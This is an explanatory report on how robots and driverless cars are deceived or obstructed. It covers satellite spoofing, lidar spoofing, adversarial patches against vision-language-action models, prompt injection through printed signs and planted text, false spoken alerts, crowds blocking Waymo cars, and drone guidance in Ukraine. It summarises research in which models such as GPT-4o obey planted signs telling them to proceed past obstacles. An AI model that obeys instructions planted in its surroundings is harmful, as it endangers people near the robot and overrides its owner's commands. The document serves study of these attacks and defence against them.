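The weak point in the calculation is q, because it depends on the robot. Intruders have much more reason to learn a trick that always works than one that works one time in five. A company that measures q in the first month, before anyone has found the trick, will therefore underestimate q. If a video of the trick then spreads, q could pass 4.8 per cent long before the company has an update ready.

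## How can a robot's senses and instructions be deceived?

An attacker can deceive a robot through the radio signals it uses to find its position, the laser pulses it uses to measure distance, its camera images, or the written or spoken words it receives. These attacks vary widely in the equipment and access they require, and in the evidence that they work outside a laboratory.

### Satellite navigation

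An outdoor robot usually gets its position from GPS, Galileo or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Its receiver times radio signals from at least four satellites, some 20,000 kilometres away, and calculates the position that matches those timings. The signals arrive with a power of only around 10^-16 watts. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt transmitter ten kilometres away would be more than 10,000 times as strong. Jamming is therefore easy, and it leaves the receiver with an inaccurate position or none.

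Spoofing takes more skill and can do more harm, because the receiver calculates a false position that looks normal. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a test on a small helicopter drone. The false signals indicated that the hovering drone was climbing, so it descended until a safety pilot took over.

*Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports measurements from Jammertest 2024, an open field trial around the village of Bleik, Norway. Researchers put receivers on the roof of a car while equipment on a mountaintop jammed and spoofed the satellite signals. In one test, a jammer of 1 to 1.6 watts made the measured position substantially less accurate.

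The damage from false satellite signals depends on what else the robot can use to find its position. A drone over open country may have little besides satellites, whereas Waymo's cars also have their maps. Drones in a swarm can compare positions with one another, but this fails if the attacker shifts every drone's position by the same amount, because the formation still looks right. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes detecting this attack by comparing the signals received by drones in different places, since signals from one nearby transmitter differ between drones in ways that signals from distant satellites would not.

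Real-world attacks on satellite navigation are well documented. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) cites a worldwide study of aviation spoofing incidents in 2024 and 2025, observations of spoofing in Russia, and a warning from UN agencies. These records mostly concern ordinary aircraft, but the same false signals can deceive a robot's receiver. Separately, armies jam the radio links that control drones.

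### Laser ranging

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds indicates an object 30 metres away. An attacker with a laser can send false echoes, which make the sensor detect objects that are not there, or overwhelm the real echoes so that it misses real objects.

The first lidar spoofing attacks added a few hundred false points to the sensor's picture of the scene. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that the best ones can now corrupt 99 per cent of the points across 83 degrees of view, or remove almost all the points across 80 degrees. Such attacks can also make a vehicle misjudge its position if it locates itself by matching lidar scans.

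Laser spoofing is hard to carry out because, as *MOBA* (2025) notes, it needs precise, synchronised hardware near the target and in its line of sight. *MOBA* describes an alternative without a laser, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained detector fails when a particular material is present. This may require less work at the time of the attack, but few outsiders can tamper with a car company's training data.

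Another method uses radio waves to disturb the sensor's electronics, which makes aiming easier. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), an attacker in one car pointed an antenna at the lidar on another and hid his own car from the other car's detection software more than 80 per cent of the time. He had to be within four metres, a distance at which few attackers would want their car to be invisible, and the target was moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour.

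*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that well-placed mirrors, which need no electronics, can add objects to a lidar's view or remove them. A car that detects a false obstacle may brake hard on an empty road.

But fooling a car's sensors does not always cause a crash. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on driverless cars, a hidden object leads to a collision only if the attack continues with little interruption, the object is close, and the car gives its lidar more weight than its other sensors when it combines their readings. A car that gives enough weight to its cameras and radar may still stop in time.

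### Printed patches

Once designed, attacks on cameras need the least equipment, and a printed sheet of paper may be enough. To make an adversarial patch, software repeatedly alters a pattern and keeps the changes that push the vision model's output furthest from normal. It tests the pattern on many images so that a single print keeps working as the robot moves.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested an adversarial patch on a real robot arm in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. OpenVLA, a freely available vision-language-action model, controlled the arm using an overhead camera. The researchers put an 18-centimetre printed patch in the workspace and ran each task 50 times with it and 50 times without. With the patch, the success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent for putting a bottle in a pot and from 58 to 8 per cent for moving a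 toy tiger between bowls.

Chance cannot plausibly explain drops that large, but a harmless picture might also have made the robot do worse, and the real-arm test did not include one for comparison. Conditions also favored the attack, because Wang and colleagues used internal information from the model, recorded the start of a run, and kept the patch roughly facing the camera.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did test a harmless picture. Their method, DURA, uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. They tried it both with full access to the robot's model and with only the ability to submit images and instructions and see which movements the model chose. The table gives failure rates in simulation for OpenVLA and for π0-FAST, a relative of the π0 model.

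| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture as a patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| DURA patch, made without model access | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA patch, made with model access | 100% | 100% |

The patch made without access to OpenVLA raised its failure rate by 62.5 percentage points. An ordinary picture accounts for 16 of those points, and the computed pattern for the rest. An older method that also lacked access produced a failure rate of only 42.3 per cent, barely higher than the ordinary picture did. Without the ordinary picture as a control, a study would have credited the older method with an effect that came almost entirely from putting something new on the table.

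Han and colleagues also made patches using a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tested them in the simulator. The failure rate was 79.3 per cent, even though they made the patches without access to the model under attack. In a test on a real arm putting bread in a basket, a printed patch made the arm freeze. The arm resumed when they removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. They give no counts for the real arm, so the test shows that the effect can occur but not how often.

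Attacking without access to the model's internals still took about 200,000 queries to the model per patch. A robot's buyer could run that many at home if the robot allowed images to be submitted freely, but a person passing it in a corridor could not.

A patch made for one robot model may also work on another. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, computed a patch on one model and tested it in simulation on four others, without using any information about their internals. The patch reduced the four models' average success rates from 93–99 per cent to 24–49 per cent, while a random pattern of the same size left them at 76–92 per cent.

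The patch lowered success rates most when it was under the object the robot had to handle. π0's success rate was 24 per cent with the patch there and 50 to 77 per cent with it elsewhere on the table. Moving the patch also let the researchers choose which part of a job would fail. When the patch was under the second of two objects, the robots completed only 10 of 300 attempts, but they handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failures.

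### Why reading makes robots easier to mislead

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that is delivering medicine to Station 101 when it passes a printed notice that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. A robot that cannot read would carry on and might find nobody there. One that can read can change its route, as a human porter would, but it may also obey a notice that a thief has put up.

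Reading is most useful to a robot in rare situations, where a sign can explain something the robot has never encountered, such as a closed corridor or a broken lift. But a vision-language model receives the owner's request and the words on the wall as parts of the same input, and it has no reliable way to tell which of them it should obey. Researchers use the term "prompt injection" for planting instructions in material that a model will read.

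In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured how well printed signs can deceive a robot. They placed an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle, so that the right decision was to stop, and added a sign telling it to proceed. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4.3 per cent of cases without the sign, 87.8 per cent with the sign on the obstacle, and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside the route. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the corresponding figures were 17.4, 54 and 42 per cent.

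These percentages measure the model's decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera, not collisions. GPT-4o's explanations are still worrying. In one case it identified the obstacle and wrote that moving forward could cause a crash, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL on unfamiliar images because it is better at reading text.

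They also tested drones. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the debris-covered roof had a sign saying it was safe, the drone chose that roof in 92 per cent of runs. A drone's tracking system, searching for a police car, identified a civilian car as its target after the researchers digitally added the police force's name.

The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words succeeded about 6 per cent of the time, even in carefully chosen colours. Signs with better words succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time in plain colours and 73 per cent in carefully chosen colours. The signs worked almost as well on images that were not used to design them, and some worked in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English.

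Models newer than GPT-4o (2024) are also vulnerable. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) misled all six models they tested by writing harmful instructions on the walls of simulated rooms. The attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time against Qwen3-VL and 59 per cent against GPT-4o. Other messages made the models abandon legitimate work.

When robots share a planner, false text that reaches one robot can also change what the others do. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, found this by putting false notices into a simulated kitchen where one language model planned for several robots. The notices could affect the other robots because the model received all their observations together. Planning for each robot separately made the attack succeed less often but did not prevent it. The researchers fed the text directly to the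 model, so their success rates are an upper bound for a robot that has to read a real notice with a camera.

### False warnings

An attacker can sometimes deceive a robot without giving it a harmful instruction. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studies false safety alerts of one to five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) that enter through a robot's microphone. The robot stops, as it should for a real alert.

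A filter could remove words such as "stop" before they reach the model, but then the robot would also ignore a worker shouting "stop" because their sleeve was caught. The attacker exploits the robot's rule of obeying warnings. That rule makes sense even when most warnings are false, since a needless stop may waste a minute, while ignoring a real warning may result in someone losing a hand.

Other defences mostly changed the kind of disruption. When they prevented the robot from stopping outright, it might repeatedly acknowledge the warning, raise false alerts of its own or wait. The work still did not get done, and these delays are harder for a monitoring system to detect than a complete stop. A robot could instead require a second sign of danger, such as a person in its path, before making a long stop. But it would have to stop before checking, so anyone who kept shouting could still slow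 it down.

### From the laboratory to the street

Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation are the attacks that work best in field conditions, because they work over long distances, on moving vehicles and in any light. Almost all publicly recorded attacks with lasers, patches and planted signs seem to be demonstrations by researchers. This is weak evidence that nobody else has tried them, because few robots have been in public places for long and an owner might mistake an attack for an ordinary failure.

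Distance probably weakens patches most. In simulation, a DURA patch made with full model access had a modest effect when it filled 1 per cent of the image or less, but the failure rate was 77 per cent when it filled 2 per cent and 99 per cent when it filled 5 per cent. Doubling the distance to a flat patch cuts its share of the image to a quarter, so a patch that fills 4 per cent of the view at one metre would fill only 1 per cent at two metres, where it might do little. The real-arm tests used fixed cameras, which also helped the attackers. A household robot that walks around would often see the patch from the side or not at all.

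Plain text should work from a wider range of angles and distances than computed patterns, because people design letters to be readable that way. The signs in *CHAI* worked in both good and poor light, and in the simulated landing they worked while the drone's height and angle changed. This makes misleading signs a more practical threat than computed patterns to robots that rely on a language model. However, a sign with an instruction to proceed would not by itself make a car hit an obstacle if the car uses such a model only for advice and has a separate system that brakes for obstacles.

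### Defences, and how attackers got round them

The most natural defence is to compare sensors. A lidar obstacle that does not appear in the camera image may be false, and a satellite position that conflicts with other information may be spoofed. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) checks satellite positions against other information in this way, and *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses a vision-language model to help detect spoofing. An attacker must then deceive two systems consistently, which is much harder than deceiving one.

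Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them, for example when a camera cannot see in the dark or a lorry blocks its view. If this happened for one second in every thousand, a car that braked at each mismatch would brake three or four times an hour. Engineers therefore have to tolerate some disagreement, and *Seeing is Deceiving* uses that tolerance to make a false obstacle created by a mirror plausible.

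Attackers can also exploit how a car weighs its sensors. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) examined software that estimates a car's position by combining satellite positioning with lidar and motion sensors. This combination usually resisted spoofing, but when the other sensors were briefly uncertain, the software relied more on the satellite position. An attacker who waited for such a moment could pull the estimate far off course. The researchers showed this on recorded drives and in simulation, not on a public road.

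*Navigating Threats* (2024) describes newer lidar sensors that vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, which should make it harder for an attacker to imitate the signal and create convincing false objects. Researchers responded with an attack that hides real objects using rapid laser pulses, which do not need to match the sensor's timing. The defence still limits what an attacker can do.

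Digital signatures are a stronger version of the same idea. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) points to Galileo's authentication service, which lets a receiver check that a navigation message came from the real system. An attacker cannot forge the message without the secret key, but he can still jam the signal. A signature alone also does not stop him from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them shortly afterwards.

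Simple image filters do very little against patches. Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred each camera image before the model received it, and the average failure rate in simulation fell only from 81 per cent to 79 or 80. Han and colleagues had similar results with compression and added noise. Neither team had to redesign its patches to get past the filters.

Adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data, gives more protection but can reduce ordinary performance. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) reports a well-known test on small photographs, in which this training raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from about 4 to 46 per cent but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 95 to 87 per cent. The loss of performance can be smaller for robots, as it was when Zhao and colleagues retrained π0.5,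 but their results also suggest that a new kind of patch could still fool the retrained model.

Filters and safety prompts have had limited success against planted text. Li and colleagues tested their attack against two existing defences, and it still succeeded 52 per cent of the time against one and 65 per cent against the other. Both defences relied on a language model to judge which text to trust.

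Chepuri and Srivastava give that judgement to a separate program instead of the language model. The owner signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. The model can propose any plan, but the program uses fixed rules to check each action against the mission. Text from a camera or microphone can inform the plan but cannot change the destination. In 240 trials with two language models, some using attacks that adapted to earlier failures, the models followed a planted change 109 times, and the program rejected every resulting action.

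The test was preliminary and used neither a robot nor a simulator. By the rule of three, 109 rejections without a miss imply a failure rate below about 3 per cent, but only for attacks like those in the test. The design relies on correct perception. If a false label makes the robot mistake one medicine package for another, the program will approve delivering the wrong one. The program also cannot restart a robot that a false warning has stopped, because it can only reject actions.

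This kind of security also gives up some of the benefit of letting the robot read notices. Even if the notice about Station 101 is genuine, the program will reject the new destination, and the robot will have to wait until someone with authority signs a new mission.

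## What happens when people obstruct or attack robots?

People can stop many robots without deceiving them. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco walked in front of a Waymo, then screamed at its three passengers, punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. One passenger, Doug Fulop, described the attack in The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). The car stayed still because the man was next to it. Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct it away while someone stood nearby, and that the locked doors would keep them safe. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off. The police arrived shortly afterwards.

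At about 3.30 a.m. on 9 May, a man grabbed the front bumper of a Waymo that had stopped at a traffic light in the city's Marina District. He and another man beat the windscreen until it cracked in front of the passenger, Sherman Watson. According to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, a remote assistant noticed that the car was not moving and called the police. Support staff could not tell Watson when officers would arrive and declined to move the car because it was blocked. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes, that Watson had no way to sound the horn, and that Waymo later refused to give him the video. Police classified the attack as "malicious mischief". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) adds that Watson may have been cut by glass and that he sought therapy.

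In May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told reporters that he had felt safe because the cameras were recording and because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Drivers are also potential victims. OSHA once reported that US taxi drivers were over 20 times as likely as other workers to be murdered on the job. In the January incident, however, a driver would probably have left within seconds.

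### The crossing game

The rule that kept these cars from moving is sensible, because software cannot reliably tell an attacker from a drunk or a lost tourist, and few people would want a taxi to run over even an attacker. But because the rule protects everyone near the car, anyone nearby can stop it.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed a milder version of this problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car play something similar at a crossing. Suppose that stepping out gains the pedestrian 1, for the time saved, that being hit costs 1,000, and that waiting is worth 0. If p is the chance that the driver will not stop, stepping out is worth on average

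(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000

If one driver in 500 is too drunk or distracted to stop, p is 0.2 per cent and the average result of stepping out is about −1, so it is better to wait. If the car always stops, p is 0 and stepping out gains 1 every time. The break-even point is about 0.1 per cent. Pedestrians can therefore gain by stepping out in front of a robotaxi even if it does not always stop. If it failed to stop once in 10,000 times, their average gain would still be 0.9.

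Pedestrians who could not tell which cars were driverless would have reason to keep giving way until about half of all cars were driverless, because human drivers would keep the average risk above 0.1 per cent. But Waymo's cars are recognisable by the conspicuous sensors on their roofs. Millard-Ball expected driverless cars to be slow in city centres because pedestrians would step out in front of them. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for a passenger, it would be like driving through "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

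### Do people exploit cautious machines?

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes a test of the crossing game in which 27 people each crossed in front of a real vehicle 20 times. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, a crash was only as bad as losing three seconds. A human operator could stop the vehicle in an emergency and did so three times. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one. The experiment therefore supports Millard-Ball's prediction about vehicles that people trust, but it is a poor guide to how they behave without that trust. People may be just as confident around a robotaxi with a long record of stopping.

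Studies without real vehicles disagree about whether pedestrians take more risks around automated cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey in which 493 Australians were more willing to take risks crossing in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. In a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles, 60 people hesitated in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. But they accepted shorter gaps when an automated car had given way in the near lane while a conventional car approached in the far one. This is dangerous because the driver of the second car may not give way.

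People are also reluctant to cooperate with machines off the road. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) reports on game experiments in which people expected machines to be benevolent but were less willing to cooperate with them than with people, and exploited them. A later study from Munich and Tokyo, described in Mindplex's *Self-driving cars and human behavior* (2025), found that Japanese participants treated machines much as they treated people, whereas American participants took advantage of machines more. Results from San Francisco may therefore not apply in Tokyo.

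Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that the cars' caution let other vehicles cut in front of them, and that yielding led to frequent hard braking. One remembered a car standing still for more than 30 minutes. These accounts are impressions rather than measurements, and the drivers and pedestrians involved may not have meant any harm.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

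A robot can also get stuck among people who would let it through. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A typical robot of the time predicted where each person nearby would walk, then looked for a path that avoided them. Its predictions became less certain the further ahead it looked. If each person could be anywhere in a strip two metres wide after two seconds, the predicted positions of two people walking side by side would fill a corridor four metres wide. The robot would find no safe path, so it would stop or make an unnecessary detour.

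Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect predictions of people's paths would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. The gaps may be narrower than the robot. People get through because others turn a shoulder or slow down for them, and a robot that treats everyone's path as fixed cannot plan on them making room.

Their remedy was to predict all the paths together, with the robot as one of the walkers:

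P(all paths | observations) ∝ ψ(all paths) × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

The separate factors describe where the robot and each person would go if they were alone. The factor ψ is close to 0 when any two paths nearly collide and close to 1 when all the paths stay apart. The most probable combination of paths is therefore usually one in which everyone, including the robot, gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path from that combination.

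Trautman and colleagues later tested the idea over 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2015). A planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version, which did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. But the method depends on people making room. If a robot moves forward expecting a man to step aside and he doesn't, it must still stop. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem of someone deliberately blocking the robot or holding its bumper.

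### Children, hitchBOT and delivery robots

In a Japanese shopping mall, children repeatedly blocked the path of a humanoid robot, insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. Brščić and colleagues used such observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely, and had the robot leave before the abuse started (*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, 2015). This reduced abuse, but leaving still interrupted the robot's work.

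In *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine about why they had seriously abused a robot. Most were curious about its reactions or enjoyed the abuse, while regarding the robot as human-like. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing. The interviews suggest that the children did not see the robot as a mere object.

Adults have done more serious damage to robots. hitchBOT, a talking robot from Canada, could not walk and relied on strangers for lifts. It crossed Canada this way in 2014 and later toured Germany and the Netherlands. In August 2015, two weeks after it began a trip across the United States, somebody in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms. Although hitchBOT was hardly autonomous, its fate illustrates that people's average behavior is a poor guide to a robot's safety in public, because one attacker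 can destroy a robot that many strangers have helped.

Security and delivery robots provoke people more directly, because they take up pavement and may appear to be watching passers-by. In 2017, people in San Francisco put a tarpaulin over a Knightscope security robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. An animal charity had deployed it, and homeless people nearby had accused it of harassment. Anderson and Shumailov's *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that passers-by also tip over delivery robots.

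Crowds have destroyed driverless cars. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) reports that a crowd burned an empty Waymo in February 2024. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people sprayed graffiti on Waymo cars and set at least five on fire. Waymo suspended service in the area. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a smaller disturbance in which men climbed on one car while a crowd cheered, and three cars were stalled at one point.

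### How often does it happen?

Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence", and in 2024 it told KQED that such events were "exceedingly rare" among about 100,000 rides a week. Neither statement included a count, and there is not enough public information to tell whether passengers are attacked on one trip in a million or one in 10,000. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, so 15 attacks on passengers would put the rate at one in a million. If the number were 100 times higher, because most victims never contact a newspaper, the rate would be one in 10,000, and someone who took 500 trips a year would have about a 5 per cent chance of being in an attack that year.

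Attack rates also vary greatly from place to place, since one determined person can change them. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police linked one man to about 30 attacks on Waymo cars in Denver after the service began there in September 2026. He stopped his Toyota in front of a Waymo car, put traffic cones around the Waymo and threw eggs at it. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* puts the local fleet at just over 100 cars. If those were as busy as Waymo's cars elsewhere, he attacked roughly one trip in 5,000. A passenger in one attack was "more shocked than scared" and said he had felt safe.

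Smaller robots probably face more abuse than self-driving cars. Nomura and colleagues found their 23 children in only 13 days of observation, which is nearly two serious cases a day for one robot. People in Chandler, Arizona, attacked Waymo's test cars at least two dozen times over about two years, or roughly once a month for a whole fleet. However, Nomura's robot stood in a mall where children could play with it freely, so a delivery robot on a quiet street would presumably face less abuse.

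### Should the cars push back?

More assertive driving would help with pedestrians who only want to save a few seconds. A car can inch forward at walking pace and still stop in time, which makes people decide whether to keep blocking it. This won't deter someone who knows the car will stop. SFist notes that Waymo's cars already drive more aggressively than they used to, though they remain very cautious around crossings.

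Deterring that person would require a real risk of injury. Suppose that people step in front of Waymo's cars on one trip in a hundred, or 150,000 times a year. Cars that failed to stop 0.2 per cent of the time would hit 300 people a year. Even if the danger deterred nine out of ten people from stepping out, the cars would hit 30 a year. Some of those would be small children or people who had not realised that a car was coming, whom the threat could not have deterred. These injuries would be far worse than delays and a few frightening attacks, most of which have ended without serious injury. The case for restraint towards people in the car's path therefore seems very strong.

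Penalties could deter people while causing far less harm than collisions. In the crossing game, a 10 per cent chance of a fine with a payoff of −20 discourages stepping out as much as a 0.2 per cent chance of being hit. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) discusses stricter enforcement against jaywalking and fences between pavement and road. These measures would make cities worse for everyone on foot, and as an alternative he suggests giving busy streets to pedestrians and having cars drop passengers at the edge.

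### Escape and passenger controls

A car that stops for people in front of it could still reverse away from someone threatening it if the road behind were clear. Koopman pointed out in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* that the cars are not programmed to flee threats, and that remote staff are not there to protect riders' personal safety. Waymo does have a team that can move a stopped car, so its refusals in January and May were at least partly a matter of policy.

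A driverless car that drives away from attackers can injure them, for example if one is holding the bumper and falls under the car, or another is standing beside a wheel. A frightened human driver who injured an attacker while fleeing could plead self-defence. The Autopian's *Waymo incident that trapped harassed passengers in car* stresses that a driverless car is not a person, and its engineers would have decided calmly, months earlier, that it should flee.

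False alarms are also a problem because attacks are rare. Suppose one trip in a million involves an attack, and the software detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one trip in 10,000. About 99 per cent of its alarms would then be false. Any automatic response therefore has to be harmless when nothing is wrong, which could allow reversing slowly along an empty street but rules out pushing through a group of people.

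Passengers often have more information about the danger than the software has. In 2024, several young men followed a Waymo and shouted at the women inside. One passenger, Stephanie, did not know how to change the route and feared leading the men to her home, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024). A dispatcher told her they could not send police to a moving vehicle. A button that redirects the car to a police station would have helped her, and a horn might have helped Watson. Neither feature would require much trust in the passenger's judgement.

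Letting passengers drive is riskier, since many take a taxi because they are drunk or cannot drive. Millard-Ball also noted in HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* that once a car has yielded, it is "probably too late" for a passenger to take over, because the pedestrian is likely to be crossing already.

### Sympathy and manners

Some companies try to make people reluctant to hurt a robot. Starship's delivery robots screech when somebody picks them up, and researchers have proposed robots that seem to be in pain. The Dutch researcher Marieke Wieringa warns that companies could use the same effect to manipulate customers, for example with a virtual pet that looks distressed until its owner pays. The interviews in the mall also suggest that if children abuse a robot to see how it reacts, a more dramatic reaction may encourage them.

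Anderson and Shumailov think robots should give people less reason to attack them. While Shumailov was walking near the Berkeley campus, a delivery robot with a smiling face on its screen sped up and kept bumping into him until he stepped off the pavement. They argue that robots need manners, by which they mean signalling what they are about to do, apologising after a bump and backing off when asked. They also suggest a standard hand sign for telling a robot to go away, and visible identification so that people can complain about a particular machine.

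This should reduce attacks by people with a grievance against the robot's behaviour, but anyone could also use the hand sign to keep a delivery robot from its destination. A robot's good manners would do little to placate people who object to its existence. Anderson and Shumailov foresaw that delivery drivers afraid for their jobs might walk in front of robot vehicles. The man in Denver may have had a similar motive, since his Toyota belonged to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*.

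His cones also work because Waymo's cars are designed to obey cones, a rule the company can hardly relax. After its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, Waymo had to make them obey cones more reliably, which also makes the trick more effective. A remote assistant could check whether the cones are genuine, but the attacker would have gained several minutes by then.

### Prosecution

Punishing attackers doesn't require making the cars less cautious, and the cars' cameras provide the evidence. In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism after four recorded attacks on Waymo cars. When someone egged Waymo cars in Denver, the district attorney's office at first saw no crime because the eggs had caused no damage. Waymo still had to take the cars out of service for cleaning, and it estimated its costs at about $2,000. The office later began collecting evidence of damage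 and looking for another legal way to stop him.

Vandalism laws fit these cases badly because they focus on damage to the car, and trapping a passenger for ten minutes may cause little. Watson's case also stalled because, according to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. A law against deliberately immobilising an occupied vehicle would address the harm more directly, and requiring the company to release footage to victims would let them pursue a case without its support. But broad obstruction laws can be used against peaceful protesters, and easier access to footage would make a taxi fleet more useful for surveillance of other people on the street.

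## How do autonomous weapons and vehicles perform in war?

An army can attack robots with jammers, decoys and guns, while the man who trapped Waymo cars in Denver had eggs and traffic cones. It also doesn't risk prosecution for breaking the enemy's machines. Most of the public evidence on how robots cope with such an opponent comes from the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Officials and manufacturers supplied much of that evidence, and they have reasons to exaggerate.

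The most common strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive aircraft that a pilot flies into a target using video from the drone. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Most are not autonomous, because a person steers every movement.

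### How jamming created demand for onboard guidance

An FPV drone uses one radio link for video and another for the pilot's commands. A jammer beside a tank can block both, and the drone then falls or flies straight on (Reuters, *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones*, 2024). These jammers were first used to protect only armies' most valuable equipment, but by November 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

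Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon to a chosen target over the last part of its path. It lets the drone finish the attack without the links. The pilot marks the target while the video still works, and the software then finds the same shape in each new image and corrects the drone's course towards it. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, a government-backed accelerator for Ukrainian defence companies, told Reuters that a simple version would add only about $150 to the cost of a drone.

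Tracking a target during a drone's final approach is a much easier job for a robot than tidying a kitchen. A drone flying at 70 kilometres per hour covers the last 200 metres in about ten seconds. In that time the software has to follow one patch of the image, but it doesn't have to recognise a tank or decide whether to attack it.

Drones can also lose contact without being jammed. In August 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed a Business Insider report that steep dives can break the satellite link of the Hornet strike drone. Satellite navigation is another weak point, so some drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. Flying without a radio link can also help a drone hide. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* reports that, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, Russia's AI-equipped drones can be harder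 for Ukrainian electronic intelligence to detect.

Besides using onboard guidance, both armies counter jamming by flying drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio noise does not affect the cable, and the pilot keeps control until impact, but the drone has to carry the cable's weight and the cable can snag.

### What people still decide

In most of these systems, a person finds and chooses the target and approves the attack, and the software tracks the target and steers. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator now working as an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that people remained closely involved in controlling every system then on the battlefield. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*.

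Once a drone has locked onto a target and lost contact with its operator, nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. The Latvian company Origin Robotics instead designed Blaze, a drone that intercepts other drones, to destroy itself if it loses its link. This protects bystanders from an unsupervised attack, but it also means a jammer can defeat the drone.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that human control is an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. This is a serious worry when software proposes targets faster than people can check them, but less so when a pilot finds a tank in the video himself before the software does anything.

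### Where the hit rates come from

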